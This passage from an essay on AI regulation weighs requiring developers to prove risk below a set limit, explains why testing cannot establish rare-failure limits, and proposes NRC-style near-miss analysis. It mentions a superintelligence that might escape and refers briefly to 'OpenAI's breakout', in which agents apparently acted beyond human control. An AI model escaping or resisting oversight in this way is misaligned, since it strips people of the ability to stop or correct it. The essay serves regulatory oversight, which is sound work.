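Stuart Russell and others would have the government set a limit on the risk and require a developer to prove that its system was below it, so lawmakers would not have to estimate the risk themselves. The Commons committee's November report favoured a somewhat similar approach, and Dwyer's demand for an extremely strong case is also similar.

Under this rule, a developer can't build a system if nobody can calculate its risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the state is still restricting people because of a danger it can't demonstrate. Russell's side can answer that a company that wants to expose everyone to an unknown risk should bear the burden of justifying it, and I think most people would accept that about a nuclear reactor next door.

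Testing alone cannot prove that a system meets a strict limit. To show with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in *N* trials, a tester needs about 3*N* trials without a failure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean tests, and a limit of 1 in 2 million would take about six million, all in conditions that match real use. Nobody can safely arrange even one realistic test of a superintelligence that might escape. The developer would instead need a theory of why the system is safe, but Zeng Yi told Sanders's panel in April that no scientific evidence or practical method yet exists for keeping superintelligence safe. For now, a strict limit would therefore amount to a ban. Supporters of the Sanders bill would welcome that, but they should say so openly rather than present the limit as a routine test that a careful company could pass.

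A loose limit, by contrast, can be too easy to meet on paper. NASA's managers could have met a limit of 1 in 10,000 with their estimate of 1 in 100,000. A developer with billions of dollars at stake has a similar reason to produce a reassuring estimate, so outside engineers would have to be able to see the evidence and reject the estimate.

Lawmakers could borrow a more modest practice from nuclear regulation now. Congress requires the NRC to study near misses at reactors. For each one, analysts calculate how likely it was to have ended in core damage, and the NRC considers that figure when deciding how many inspectors to send. An AI regulator could similarly estimate how likely it was, given what the agents had already done in OpenAI's breakout, that people would fail to stop them. At first, the estimate would depend on expert judgment, but the experts would be judging a real event with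 logs to examine. As incidents accumulated, other people could check how often the experts were right.
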